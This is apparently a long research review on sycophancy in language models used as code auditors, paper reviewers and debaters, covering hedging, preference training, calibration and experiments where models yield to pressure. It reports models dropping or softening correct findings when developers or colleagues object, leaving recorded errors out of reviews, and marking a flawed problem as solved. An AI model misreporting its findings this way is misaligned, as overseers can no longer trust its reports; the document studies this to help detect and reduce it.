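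Zhao and Hawkins also sorted the wording of all 1,248 responses into Brown and Levinson's categories, using two other language models as annotators and checking their labels by hand. Both people and models gave more compliments for better work. People also dropped hedges and indirect phrasing when they had good news to give, but the models kept using them. Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers will take hedged praise as a sign that the work is worse than it is.

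A wish to please can't explain the extra hedges in praise. When work is good, saying so plainly is both the most informative choice and a pleasant one, so in the polite-speech model a larger weight on pleasing leads to exaggerated praise rather than hedging. The extra hedges look more like a stylistic habit, or like the self-protective caution that Hyland described in academics. The study is limited evidence about error reports, because people soften criticism too and the models' hedging most clearly exceeded people's in praise. The results therefore don't show that these models softened criticism much more than a human reviewer would. They do suggest that a hedge from such a model carries less information, since it also appears where a person would see no need for one.

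The data don't show that evaluators preferred the models because the models hedged. The responses that evaluators preferred and the ones they rejected used politeness strategies in similar proportions, and the small difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.087). Zhao and Hawkins guess that evaluators paid little attention to the stated goal and picked whichever response sounded nicer, but the researchers could not identify what made it sound nicer.

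### One line of instruction

The three models that wrote freely all date from 2024, several generations before those in use at the end of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers models from early 2025. It estimates the weights in Yoon and colleagues' formula for systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. The weights summarise which phrases a system picks, so they apply to software as well as to people.

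When given no goal, these systems strongly favored being informative. Models that reason in text before answering did so more than models that don't. The φ scale runs from 0, where the speaker projects pure kindness, to 1, where the speaker projects pure informativeness. A small amount of reasoning raised the estimate of φ by 0.23, and a larger amount raised it by no more than that.

This changed when Murthy and colleagues told the systems to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. In all three companies' models, the weight on informing fell, the weight on self-presentation rose and φ dropped sharply. People given the same goals shifted much less. Reasoning didn't prevent the change, and the largest shifts came between no reasoning and a little reasoning. Murthy and colleagues interpret this combination of projecting kindness and giving little real information as a signature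 of sycophancy.

A sentence in the auditor's instructions may be the immediate cause of a vague audit report. A company that asks its AI code reviewer to be "supportive of junior developers" could get more softening than a human reviewer would produce given the same request. This is an inference, though, from a test that used cakes and poems and permitted only eight answers. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend the method to free text but ran into technical problems, partly because smaller models failed to produce a good range of alternative phrases.

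### What people reward

Many researchers trace a model's wish-to-please behaviour to preference training. In this stage, people or other models compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer fits a reward score *r* to these choices, so that the chance of answer A beating answer B is 1/(1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)). The model then learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. If training runs to its mathematical optimum, then

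new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Preference training can turn a slight taste for softness into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer "this might be a bug" to "this is a bug" in 55% of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the hedged version by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that hedged 30% of its bug reports before training would hedge 76% of them afterwards. Real training usually stops short of the optimum and chooses among far more than two wordings, but the direction is the same. *When the market asks no price* cites a formal analysis in which Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that sycophancy follows from the training objective when endorsing a user's beliefs tends to go with a higher reward.

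The argument depends on raters favouring soft answers, but most of the evidence is about agreement and validation. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring softness. They introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for how far models go to protect a user's face when giving advice. Early versions measured indirect language, as well as emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing of a problem. The researchers also found that preference datasets reward social sycophancy.

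Advice can be indirect for reasons other than politeness. In the version of the benchmark that other researchers have since used, a judge model marks an answer as indirect if it avoids direct guidance, and an adviser might do that because the question has no clear answer. Comparing models with people who answered the same questions removes some of this ambiguity, but not all of it, because a model and a person may be unsure about different things.

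There is better evidence that people like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often eleven models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. It reports that the models did so 49% more often than people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats this as a relative figure, with a model "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view. The paper's text also reads as a relative increase, but its chart suggests a difference in percentage points. For general advice questions, the chart labels each model with its difference from a human baseline of 39%, and the average difference is 48. In percentage points, that would put the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would put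 them at only 58%.

Another result from the same study avoids the problem. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The advantage in rated quality was 9% in the 2025 preprint. If the people who rate answers for preference training share this preference, the training would make models more sycophantic, and companies that track how often users return would have a reason not to correct it.

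People also choose agreement after trying the alternatives. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective. A developer who wants to find bugs may therefore rate a critic differently from someone who wants company.

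Some developers train models directly for warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that language models made more factual errors and more often went along with users' false beliefs after being trained to sound warm and empathetic, so the training changed what the models claimed was true as well as their tone.

The preference for agreement makes a preference for soft wording plausible, but these experiments did not measure the two separately. None of them asked people to choose between a hedged and a plain report that made the same claim. Agreement and hedging are distinct, since an answer can tell users they were right without hedging or hedge heavily while telling them they were wrong.

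### Softness before preference training

If preference training is the main cause, models should become noticeably more sycophantic during that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, in pre-training, and then to imitate example answers to users' requests, in instruction tuning. Preference training follows, and two of the models then practised on problems with checkable answers in a final stage.

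Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on every copy. ELEPHANT is the most relevant here, because its score averages in the measure of indirectness along with validation and acceptance of the user's framing:

| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
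| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

All three scores rose by at least 27 points with instruction tuning. Preference training then raised one by four points and slightly lowered the other two. Across the three benchmarks and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

The other benchmarks measure whether a model echoes a user's opinions and whether it gives up a correct answer when the user objects. All three models gave up correct answers less often during instruction tuning, while the ELEPHANT scores rose sharply. A model can evidently become softer while holding on to more of its correct answers, which is a good reason to separate courtesy from sycophancy when looking for causes.

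Yang and colleagues then looked at the training data. In each model's internal activity, they found a direction associated with sycophantic answers, confirmed that pushing the activity along it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were instruction-tuning sets. On average, preference data activated it about as strongly as instruction data in two of the three model families, but there was far less preference data. They describe this evidence as suggestive, not as proof of cause.

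The jump in the table is partly due to the method. A model that has only been pre-trained doesn't hold conversations, so Yang and colleagues gave it a plainer prompt than the later versions and scored only its coherent answers. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between instruction tuning and preference training, which is the evidence against the usual account.

Human preferences could still affect a model indirectly, through its instruction-tuning data. Developers often include answers written by earlier chat models in this data. If preference training had made those models soft, a new model would learn the softness by imitation before its own preference training began. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may contribute more to the softness than users' tastes do. That holds for the models they tested, but it doesn't settle where the tone of the data first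 came from. Those models also had only three to eight billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens in the far larger ones that companies sell.

Other results also suggest that models learn much of the pattern during pre-training. In Zhao and Hawkins's multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 70B matched human choices almost as well after pre-training alone (a correlation of 0.66) as it did in its finished version (0.73). For Qwen2.5 72B, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.66. Human-written text apparently contains enough examples of tact for a large model to learn when "wasn't terrible" is the polite thing to say.

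Preference data still has some effect. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two sets of preference data and tracked the weights on pleasing and informing during training. One set, from Anthropic, records people's judgments of which answers are helpful and harmless. The other, UltraFeedback, contains machine-generated ratings for qualities such as truthfulness. Anthropic's set led to a higher weight on pleasing, while UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

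But Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama with every dataset and training method Murthy and colleagues used. Both models had already gone through their makers' instruction tuning, so the lasting difference could come from that stage or from pre-training. Either way, a security firm that adapts an open model for code review starts with a tone set by the model's earlier training. Training the model further on the firm's own reviewers' preferences will probably shift that tone without replacing it.

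## When social pressure changes the finding itself

A soft tone is only a problem of wording as long as the critic still reports its finding and keeps the same confidence in it. Pressure from the people whose work is under review can go further. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that an attacker can bypass the login check, and the developer replies, "I'm confident this code is fine." The auditor's next report can fail in three ways:

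| Failure | Probability before the reply | Probability after the reply | What the overseer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened wording | 90% | 90% | "You may want to double-check this condition." |
| Changed judgment | 90% | 40% | "This condition is probably fine." |
| Omitted finding | 90% | 90% | Nothing about the login check |

Rewording fixes the report only if the auditor softened its wording without changing its judgment. In that case, an editor could ask the auditor for its probability and put the 90% in the sentence. If the judgment has changed, the auditor will answer 40%, and if the auditor left the finding out, the editor has no sentence to revise. To tell which failure occurred, someone has to ask the auditor specifically about the login check, both before and after the developer replies.

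Studies often mix these failures together. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models the same Reddit posts twice, once as a third party's account and once as the user's own. The models consistently softened or withheld negative judgments when the post was presented as the user's own, especially if the user seemed lonely or distressed. Many of these replies were non-committal, which could mean softened wording or an omission. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a clearer case of softened wording. Models responding to false claims in five languages, from English to Yoruba, obscured their disagreement with affirmative and indirect phrases, but an editor could still recover it.

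### Findings lost on the way to the report

When a reviewer notices an error but omits it, the omission is hard to detect because the review looks the same as if the reviewer had missed the error. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents an AI reviewer that keeps a log while it investigates a paper. In a test on 115 papers, each with one inserted error, it listed the error among the paper's weaknesses 27% of the time. Most of the failures were oversights or faulty reasoning, but the log showed that in some cases the reviewer had recorded the error and then left it out of the review.

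When an AI critique omits an error, that is only weak evidence that the system withheld it out of tact, because even good systems often miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71.

A model can also omit a finding from its reported status without any social pressure. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models a beam problem in which a gauge reading contradicts the physics. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent but still returned a solution marked as solved. GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. A program that read only the status would miss the flaw Fable described.

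Review scores can hide errors in the same way. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 papers to contradict the rest of the text. AI reviewers quoted wrong numbers in their reviews but lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An editor who sorted submissions by score would hardly notice the errors.

### Telling a code reviewer that the code is clean

*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of a changed judgment in code review. A code smell is a sign of poor design, such as an overly long method, rather than a bug that breaks the program. The study tested two small open models, the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on 175 code samples for each of four smells. Each model rated the smell's severity as none,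 minor, major or critical.

A neutral prompt asked only for a rating. Three leading prompts used the same code but added a claim that it was clean. In one, the user was "100% confident" of this. In another, the stated reason was that the code had passed an automated checker with no warnings, and in the third, that it followed all the standard design principles. A flip was any answer that differed from the model's answer to the neutral prompt.

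They also tested a prompt that required the model to look for evidence before giving a rating. It told the model to treat the user's comment as an unverified claim and gave it a checklist of features to look for in the code. The model had to base its rating on how many features it found, answering "none" if it found no features and "major" if it found two or more clear ones. The ranges below cover both models and, for the leading prompts, all three versions. Recall is the share of real smells that the model found.

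| Code smell | Flips, leading prompts | Flips, evidence first | Recall, leading prompts | Recall, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (a class that does too much) | 43–51% | 13–16% | 3–37% | 43–56% |
| Feature Envy (a method that relies on another class's data) | 66–73% | 18–20% | 0–36% | 39–59% |
| Data Class (a class that only stores data) | 58–64% | 42–46% | 2–17% | 35–52% |
| Long Method | 38–53% | 22–27% | 0–58% | 56–63% |

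The evidence-first prompt helped a lot with Blob and Feature Envy. It left many flips for Data Class, although Fahad and colleagues summarise the remaining flips as 12–26%. For Long Method, Llama did no better with it than with the prompt about design principles. Because the evidence-first prompt combined a warning, a checklist and a scoring rule, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

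Most of the flips behind the highest flip rate, 72.6%, removed false alarms. Qwen answered "none" for all 175 Feature Envy samples under each leading prompt, which changed 127 of its answers. It must have flagged those 127 samples under the neutral prompt, but the dataset contains only 42 real cases of Feature Envy, so at least 85 of the flips were corrections. The pressure still did serious harm, because Qwen then missed every real case.

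This looks like a change in how readily the model raises any alarm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a similar result from Shahriar and colleagues, who added cues such as an earlier verdict of "SAFE" to code and tested eight models. The cues changed how readily the models flagged code more than how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code. An overseer who counts only false alarms could mistake such a change for an improvement.

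The leading prompts also included an explicit request for a rating of "none", so some flips may have come from following an instruction. A developer who only says the code is clean applies less pressure.

The amount of hedging in the explanations did not reliably show whether the model's judgment had changed. Fahad and colleagues sorted the language of each explanation into hedging, agreement with the user and talk about code structure. In Qwen's explanations about Feature Envy, hedges made up 18% of this language with the neutral prompt and less than 1% with each leading prompt. Qwen hedged least when it missed every real case. For Blob, hedging stayed at about a third under two of the leading prompts and fell to a tenth under the other.

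### The client, the colleague and the boss

Those two code models date from 2024. In November 2026, *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine newer models, including models from OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 families, on financial audits of a fictional manufacturer.

In one case, the company has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team expected $1,950,000. Management explains the gap with two items of $550,000 each, but its documents support only one of them, so the evidence supports an estimate of $1,400,000. After the model gives its estimate, the client's chief financial officer, a fellow auditor or the partner in charge of the audit says it is too high or too low and asks the model to reconsider, without offering evidence. Wang counted the model as yielding if it moved its estimate by more than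 $110,000 in the requested direction. The analysis covers only the 371 runs in which the model's first estimate was the supported figure.

When the client's finance chief asked for a lower estimate, which would make the company look more profitable, the models lowered theirs in 2 of 371 trials. None of the GPT-6 or Claude models did so. Under pressure from the partner or the fellow auditor, these six models lowered their estimates in only 10 of 538 trials.

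The six models complied more often when a colleague asked for a higher, more cautious estimate. They raised their estimate in 25% of trials when the partner asked, 19% when the fellow auditor asked, and 4% after a neutral request to confirm or revise it. The rate for the partner ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Two open-weight models complied far more often. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate for the partner in all 38 trials, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48.

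This is a large improvement on older models. Wang cites a question-answering benchmark where advanced models accepted an authoritative false claim at most 11% of the time, compared with 80% for an older model. In a code audit, the developer is much like the client, and the head of security is closer to the partner. If the pattern carries over, the newest auditors will mostly resist a developer who wants a bug dropped, but some will overstate a bug when the head of security thinks they are being too lenient.

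Wang also tested mild bribes. In some messages, the finance chief added that the company would soon be hiring and that the human auditor would have a good chance "if this audit goes well". The models then referred the matter to a more senior person in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the extra sentence was about an office move. Referral is better than a quiet change because it keeps the disputed estimate in front of someone who can judge it. When the partner hinted at a promotion instead, the GPT-6 models referred the matter in 72% of trials, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did.

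The challenges were short and polite, and the case files set out the evidence item by item. A long argument about a tangled codebase would be a harder test.

### Claims that take longer to refute

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (October 2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined what makes a model yield to pressure. They asked eight models 200 questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed for a particular answer three times. On questions with a known answer, the user always pushed for a wrong one. The researchers varied the user's tactics, which included appeals to authority and emotional pleas.

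The type of question mattered most. By the end of the conversation, the models had adopted the user's answer for 1.3% of established facts and 29.7% of difficult logic puzzles. On personal choices, which had no correct answer, they endorsed the user's preference in 77% of conversations. The user's tactics made little difference. Repeating the answer worked 15.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacious arguments.

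The models adopted the user's wrong answer to a puzzle more often when it was harder to disprove. Each puzzle came with a list of clues, and the researchers used a computer program to find the fewest clues needed to disprove the user's answer. When one clue was enough, the models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations. When they needed 12 or 16, they adopted it in 48%. Paired questions used the same puzzle and clues, so the length of the text can't explain the difference.

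Most of these concessions came on puzzles the model couldn't solve. On hard puzzles, a model gave in 3.5% of the time when it could solve the puzzle reliably and 35.5% of the time when it couldn't solve it. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish a flip, in which a model abandons an answer it can reach, from deference, in which it follows a confident user because it has no answer of its own.

The researchers reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort. Luna solved 98% of the hard puzzles, up from 24%, and neither model adopted a wrong answer in any of almost 1,200 conversations about reasoning problems. On personal choices, Sonnet endorsed the user's preference in 25% of conversations, down from 44%, while Luna still did so in about 90%.

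The result comes from logic puzzles, not code, but it suggests that an auditor is most likely to give up findings it can't quickly demonstrate. Suppose the developer says, "Nothing gets past this check." An auditor can refute this in one step if it has recorded an empty token that logs anyone in. If its finding depends on how twelve files interact, it has to rebuild the whole argument under pressure. It would be safer for the auditor to save a failing input or a short proof with every finding before anyone disputes it.

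### Reviewing work in front of its author

Feedback on someone's work is more a matter of taste than a logic puzzle is, and models remain easier to sway there. The standard test comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). A model comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, then comments on it again after the user says they like it, dislike it, wrote it or did not write it. In the 2023 tests, the assistants of the time gave more favourable feedback when users said they had written the work.

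Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini. They used another model to judge which of two pieces of feedback was more positive. They left out ties, so a statement with no effect would score about 50%. They instructed the "objective" version of the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement.

| User's statement | More positive than neutral feedback, standard model | More positive than neutral feedback, "objective" version |
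|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Claiming authorship still led to kinder feedback in 2026, and the instruction removed about half of the effect. Stating an opinion had a larger effect, since users who said they disliked the work almost always got harsher feedback. Protecting authors' feelings would not alone explain that harsher feedback, which looks more like agreement with the user.

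The test does not show which failure made the feedback kinder. A review can be more positive because it adds praise to the same list of errors, rates the errors as less serious, or leaves some out. Telling these apart would require counting the errors in both versions.

The same instruction also helped GPT-5.4-mini keep its factual answers. After repeated challenges on questions about common misconceptions, 59.6% of the standard model's final answers were correct, compared with 81.9% for the objective version. The two scored about the same on general knowledge when no user was arguing with them, so the gap did not come from a difference in knowledge.

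AI systems that review scientific papers are often lenient even when no author is arguing with them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 conference papers and found that the model inflated the ratings of weaker papers but agreed more closely with people about strong ones. Leniency toward weaker papers hides more problems because those papers have more of them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found enthusiastic phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by people.

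Leniency also varies a lot between models that follow the same instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI. An editor can partly correct for a reviewer that is generous to everyone by comparing its scores with one another. This doesn't work if the reviewer's generosity depends on who the author is or how strongly they complain.

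The evidence suggests that AI reviewers don't simply defer to prestigious authors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) attached prestigious names, obscure names or no names to the same manuscripts. One model's average scores were 7.44, 7.38 and 7.43 respectively, and the names did not change how well either of the two models tested detected errors.

Complaints seem to matter more. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that confident rebuttals with no new evidence raised two AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.53 points out of 10. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that AI reviewers performed worse after reading authors' rebuttals, and suggests excessive deference as a possible reason. Authors sometimes clear up misunderstandings, so a reviewer should sometimes raise a score after a rebuttal, but its decisions should then improve.

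### Debaters that concede too soon

In a debate between AI agents, each agent's job is to expose the other's errors. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy in this setting as agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task, as when a debater drops a correct answer to match another agent's wrong one. A judge may then count the matching answers as two separate opinions, although one agent only copied the other. If the debater had hedged its correct answer instead of dropping it, the judge would still have seen some sign of the disagreement.

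*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that earlier experiments showed debate can reduce accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, as agents move from correct to incorrect answers. It adds that those experiments did not separate the effect of the other agents' arguments from the effect of a longer, differently structured prompt. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have little to do with agents agreeing with one another.

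Survey researchers have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for correct ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) applied this idea by offering debating agents a payoff for being correct, but they switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as before. Agents with no inclination to please would do the same if they persuaded one another with plausible but faulty reasoning.

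### When changing the answer is right

An auditor should sometimes change its finding when challenged, because the developer may know something the auditor doesn't. *PARROT* (2025) describes SycEval, a test in which models changed their answers under challenge about 58% of the time, mostly from wrong to right.

A correct result doesn't prove that the model changed its answer for a good reason, since a model that always adopts the user's view will be right whenever the user is. A wrong result doesn't prove sycophancy either, because some models would give a different answer if anyone asked the same question again. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that tests based on "Are you sure?" do not separate sycophancy from this instability. The neutral message in Wang's audit experiment addresses the problem by measuring how often estimates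 change when nobody has objected.

Suppose the auditor is 90% confident that a bug is real, and the developer objects without giving a reason. If developers dispute 80% of false findings and 40% of real ones, an objection is twice as likely when the finding is false. It therefore halves the odds that the bug is real, from 9 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1, and the auditor's confidence should fall to about 82%. Confidence should fall to 40% only if developers dispute false findings 13.5 times as often as real ones.

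A reason can justify a much larger change. If the developer says that another server rejects empty tokens before they reach the login check, the auditor can check that server's settings. If the developer is right, the auditor should withdraw the finding.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of change apart by challenging both true and false findings, sometimes with a sound reason and sometimes with insistence alone. A critic that updates rationally will drop false findings when given a sound reason and keep true ones when given only insistence. It will also respond to a reason the same way whether the developer or a colleague with nothing at stake offers it. *BASIL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a formal measure.

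A critic trained to be stubborn would fail half of this test, because it would also resist useful evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that methods for reducing how much models give in without evidence often made them worse at accepting useful evidence, even when the researchers tried to optimise both at once. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also treats separating these two behaviours as an unsolved problem.

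The critic's explanation is only a partial safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* notes that models often give invented or uncheckable reasoning even when their verdicts about vulnerabilities are correct. An auditor that withdraws the login finding should therefore name the setting that blocks empty tokens, and the overseer should check that the setting exists.

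## Whether a model's hedges track its confidence

Removing politeness hedges from an error report helps the overseer only if the critic's confidence predicts whether the error is real. For example, two code auditors might both write "I am 90% confident that attackers can bypass this check." One is right nine times in ten when it gives that number, while the other picks its numbers at random. Candid wording makes the first auditor's report more useful, but it doesn't help with the second's, because that auditor's stated confidence is unrelated to whether the error is real.

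Researchers have looked for signs of a model's confidence in its internal workings, in the numbers it gives when asked, and in its ordinary wording. Most of the tests use trivia and exam questions, where nobody's feelings are at stake, so courtesy is unlikely to explain a mismatch between wording and confidence.

### Internal, elicited and stated confidence

Researchers study three kinds of confidence in an auditor model. Elicited confidence is the number the model gives when asked, and stated confidence is what its wording conveys. Researchers estimate the third kind, internal confidence, from the model's computation or repeated behaviour, without relying on what it writes about itself.

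Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in several ways. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probability of answer "B". They can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, or train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct.

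Suppose the auditor reports the login bypass in eight of ten fresh runs, answers "90%" when asked, and writes "you may want to double-check this condition." Its internal confidence is about 80%, its elicited confidence is 90%, and its stated confidence is unclear from the wording. Courtesy explains only the gap between the number and the words. If the number were badly wrong, clearer wording would still convey the wrong confidence. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the bug is real either, since a model can report the same imaginary bug in all ten runs.

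### Calibration error and ranking

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from the actual rate of being right. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose the auditor reports ten findings at 90% confidence and ten at 40%. Seven of the 90% findings turn out to be real, as do three of the 40% findings. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

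AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The auditor's ten real and ten false findings make 100 pairs. The real finding has the higher number in 49 pairs, the two are equal in 42, and the false one is higher in 9, so the AUROC is (49 + 21)/100 = 0.70. Random numbers would score 0.50, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

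A critic can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the auditor gave all twenty findings 50% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because half of them are real, but its AUROC would be 0.50. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always gives its average success rate as its confidence.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine problems, or 10%. The estimates still separated the problems it settled from the rest better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled two of the 42 problems it rated from 50% to 59%, and three of the eight it rated from 80% to 89%. An overseer could use estimates like these to decide what to look at first, but would need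 a record of past results to know how often the model succeeds on problems it rates at 80%.

The probabilities that models state when asked vary a great deal between models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *ConfidenceBench*. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which rewards both good calibration and good ranking. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

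Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so stronger models released since may do better still. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367, so an overseer can't assume that a recent model is well calibrated.

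### Wrong answers without a hedge

Few users ask for a probability, so a model's default wording matters more in practice. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Two raters split most of the answers between them, marked each one, and noted whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

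The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, though this was more than the 11.1% of right answers they hedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Even so, hedging predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

The two hedging rates explain why it was so low. If wording simply divides answers into hedged and unhedged, the AUROC is

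(1 + 0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.57,

close to the reported figure, which also counts emphatic wording such as "definitely" as a separate level. In about 70% of pairs, the right and wrong answers are either both hedged or, far more often, both unhedged, so the wording cannot rank them. The models' main failing was that they rarely hedged at all.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers they hedged did not rise significantly (22.3% to 27.3%). Users could therefore tell little from the wording about whether a model was guessing.

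The study compares hedges with correctness, not with confidence. An unhedged wrong answer may therefore reflect misplaced confidence rather than misleading wording. The raters also did not count "likely" and "generally" as hedges, which makes the 75.3% somewhat too high. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning and were told to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging.

An earlier experiment suggests that the wording is at least partly to blame. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared models' default wording with their wording after an instruction to hedge when unsure. They also asked for a number. To score the wording, they trained a small program on people's ratings of how confident various sentences sounded. These are the AUROCs for three of the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

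| Model | Default wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Elicited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Claude Sonnet 4 could evidently tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones, but its default wording left out much of that difference. A model told to hedge may refuse more often, and Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence, so some of the improvement may come from refusals.

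The table also shows that asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't always recover the information missing from its wording. It did for GPT-5, but Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were no better than chance, so an overseer couldn't rely on them to check whether that model's hedges were merely polite.

### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

Unusual hedges would do little harm if each one had a stable meaning. If an auditor's "possibly" findings had consistently proved real 80% of the time, the overseer could read "possibly" as 80%, whatever other people mean by it.

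Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models and seven question sets. They defined the meaning of a phrase such as "fairly certain" as the share of answers containing it that were correct. Meanings calculated from one part of a question set held up fairly well on the rest, with an average calibration error of 8.2%. On other question sets, the error rose to 17.7%, slightly worse than the 16.6% for confidence levels the models gave as numbers when asked.

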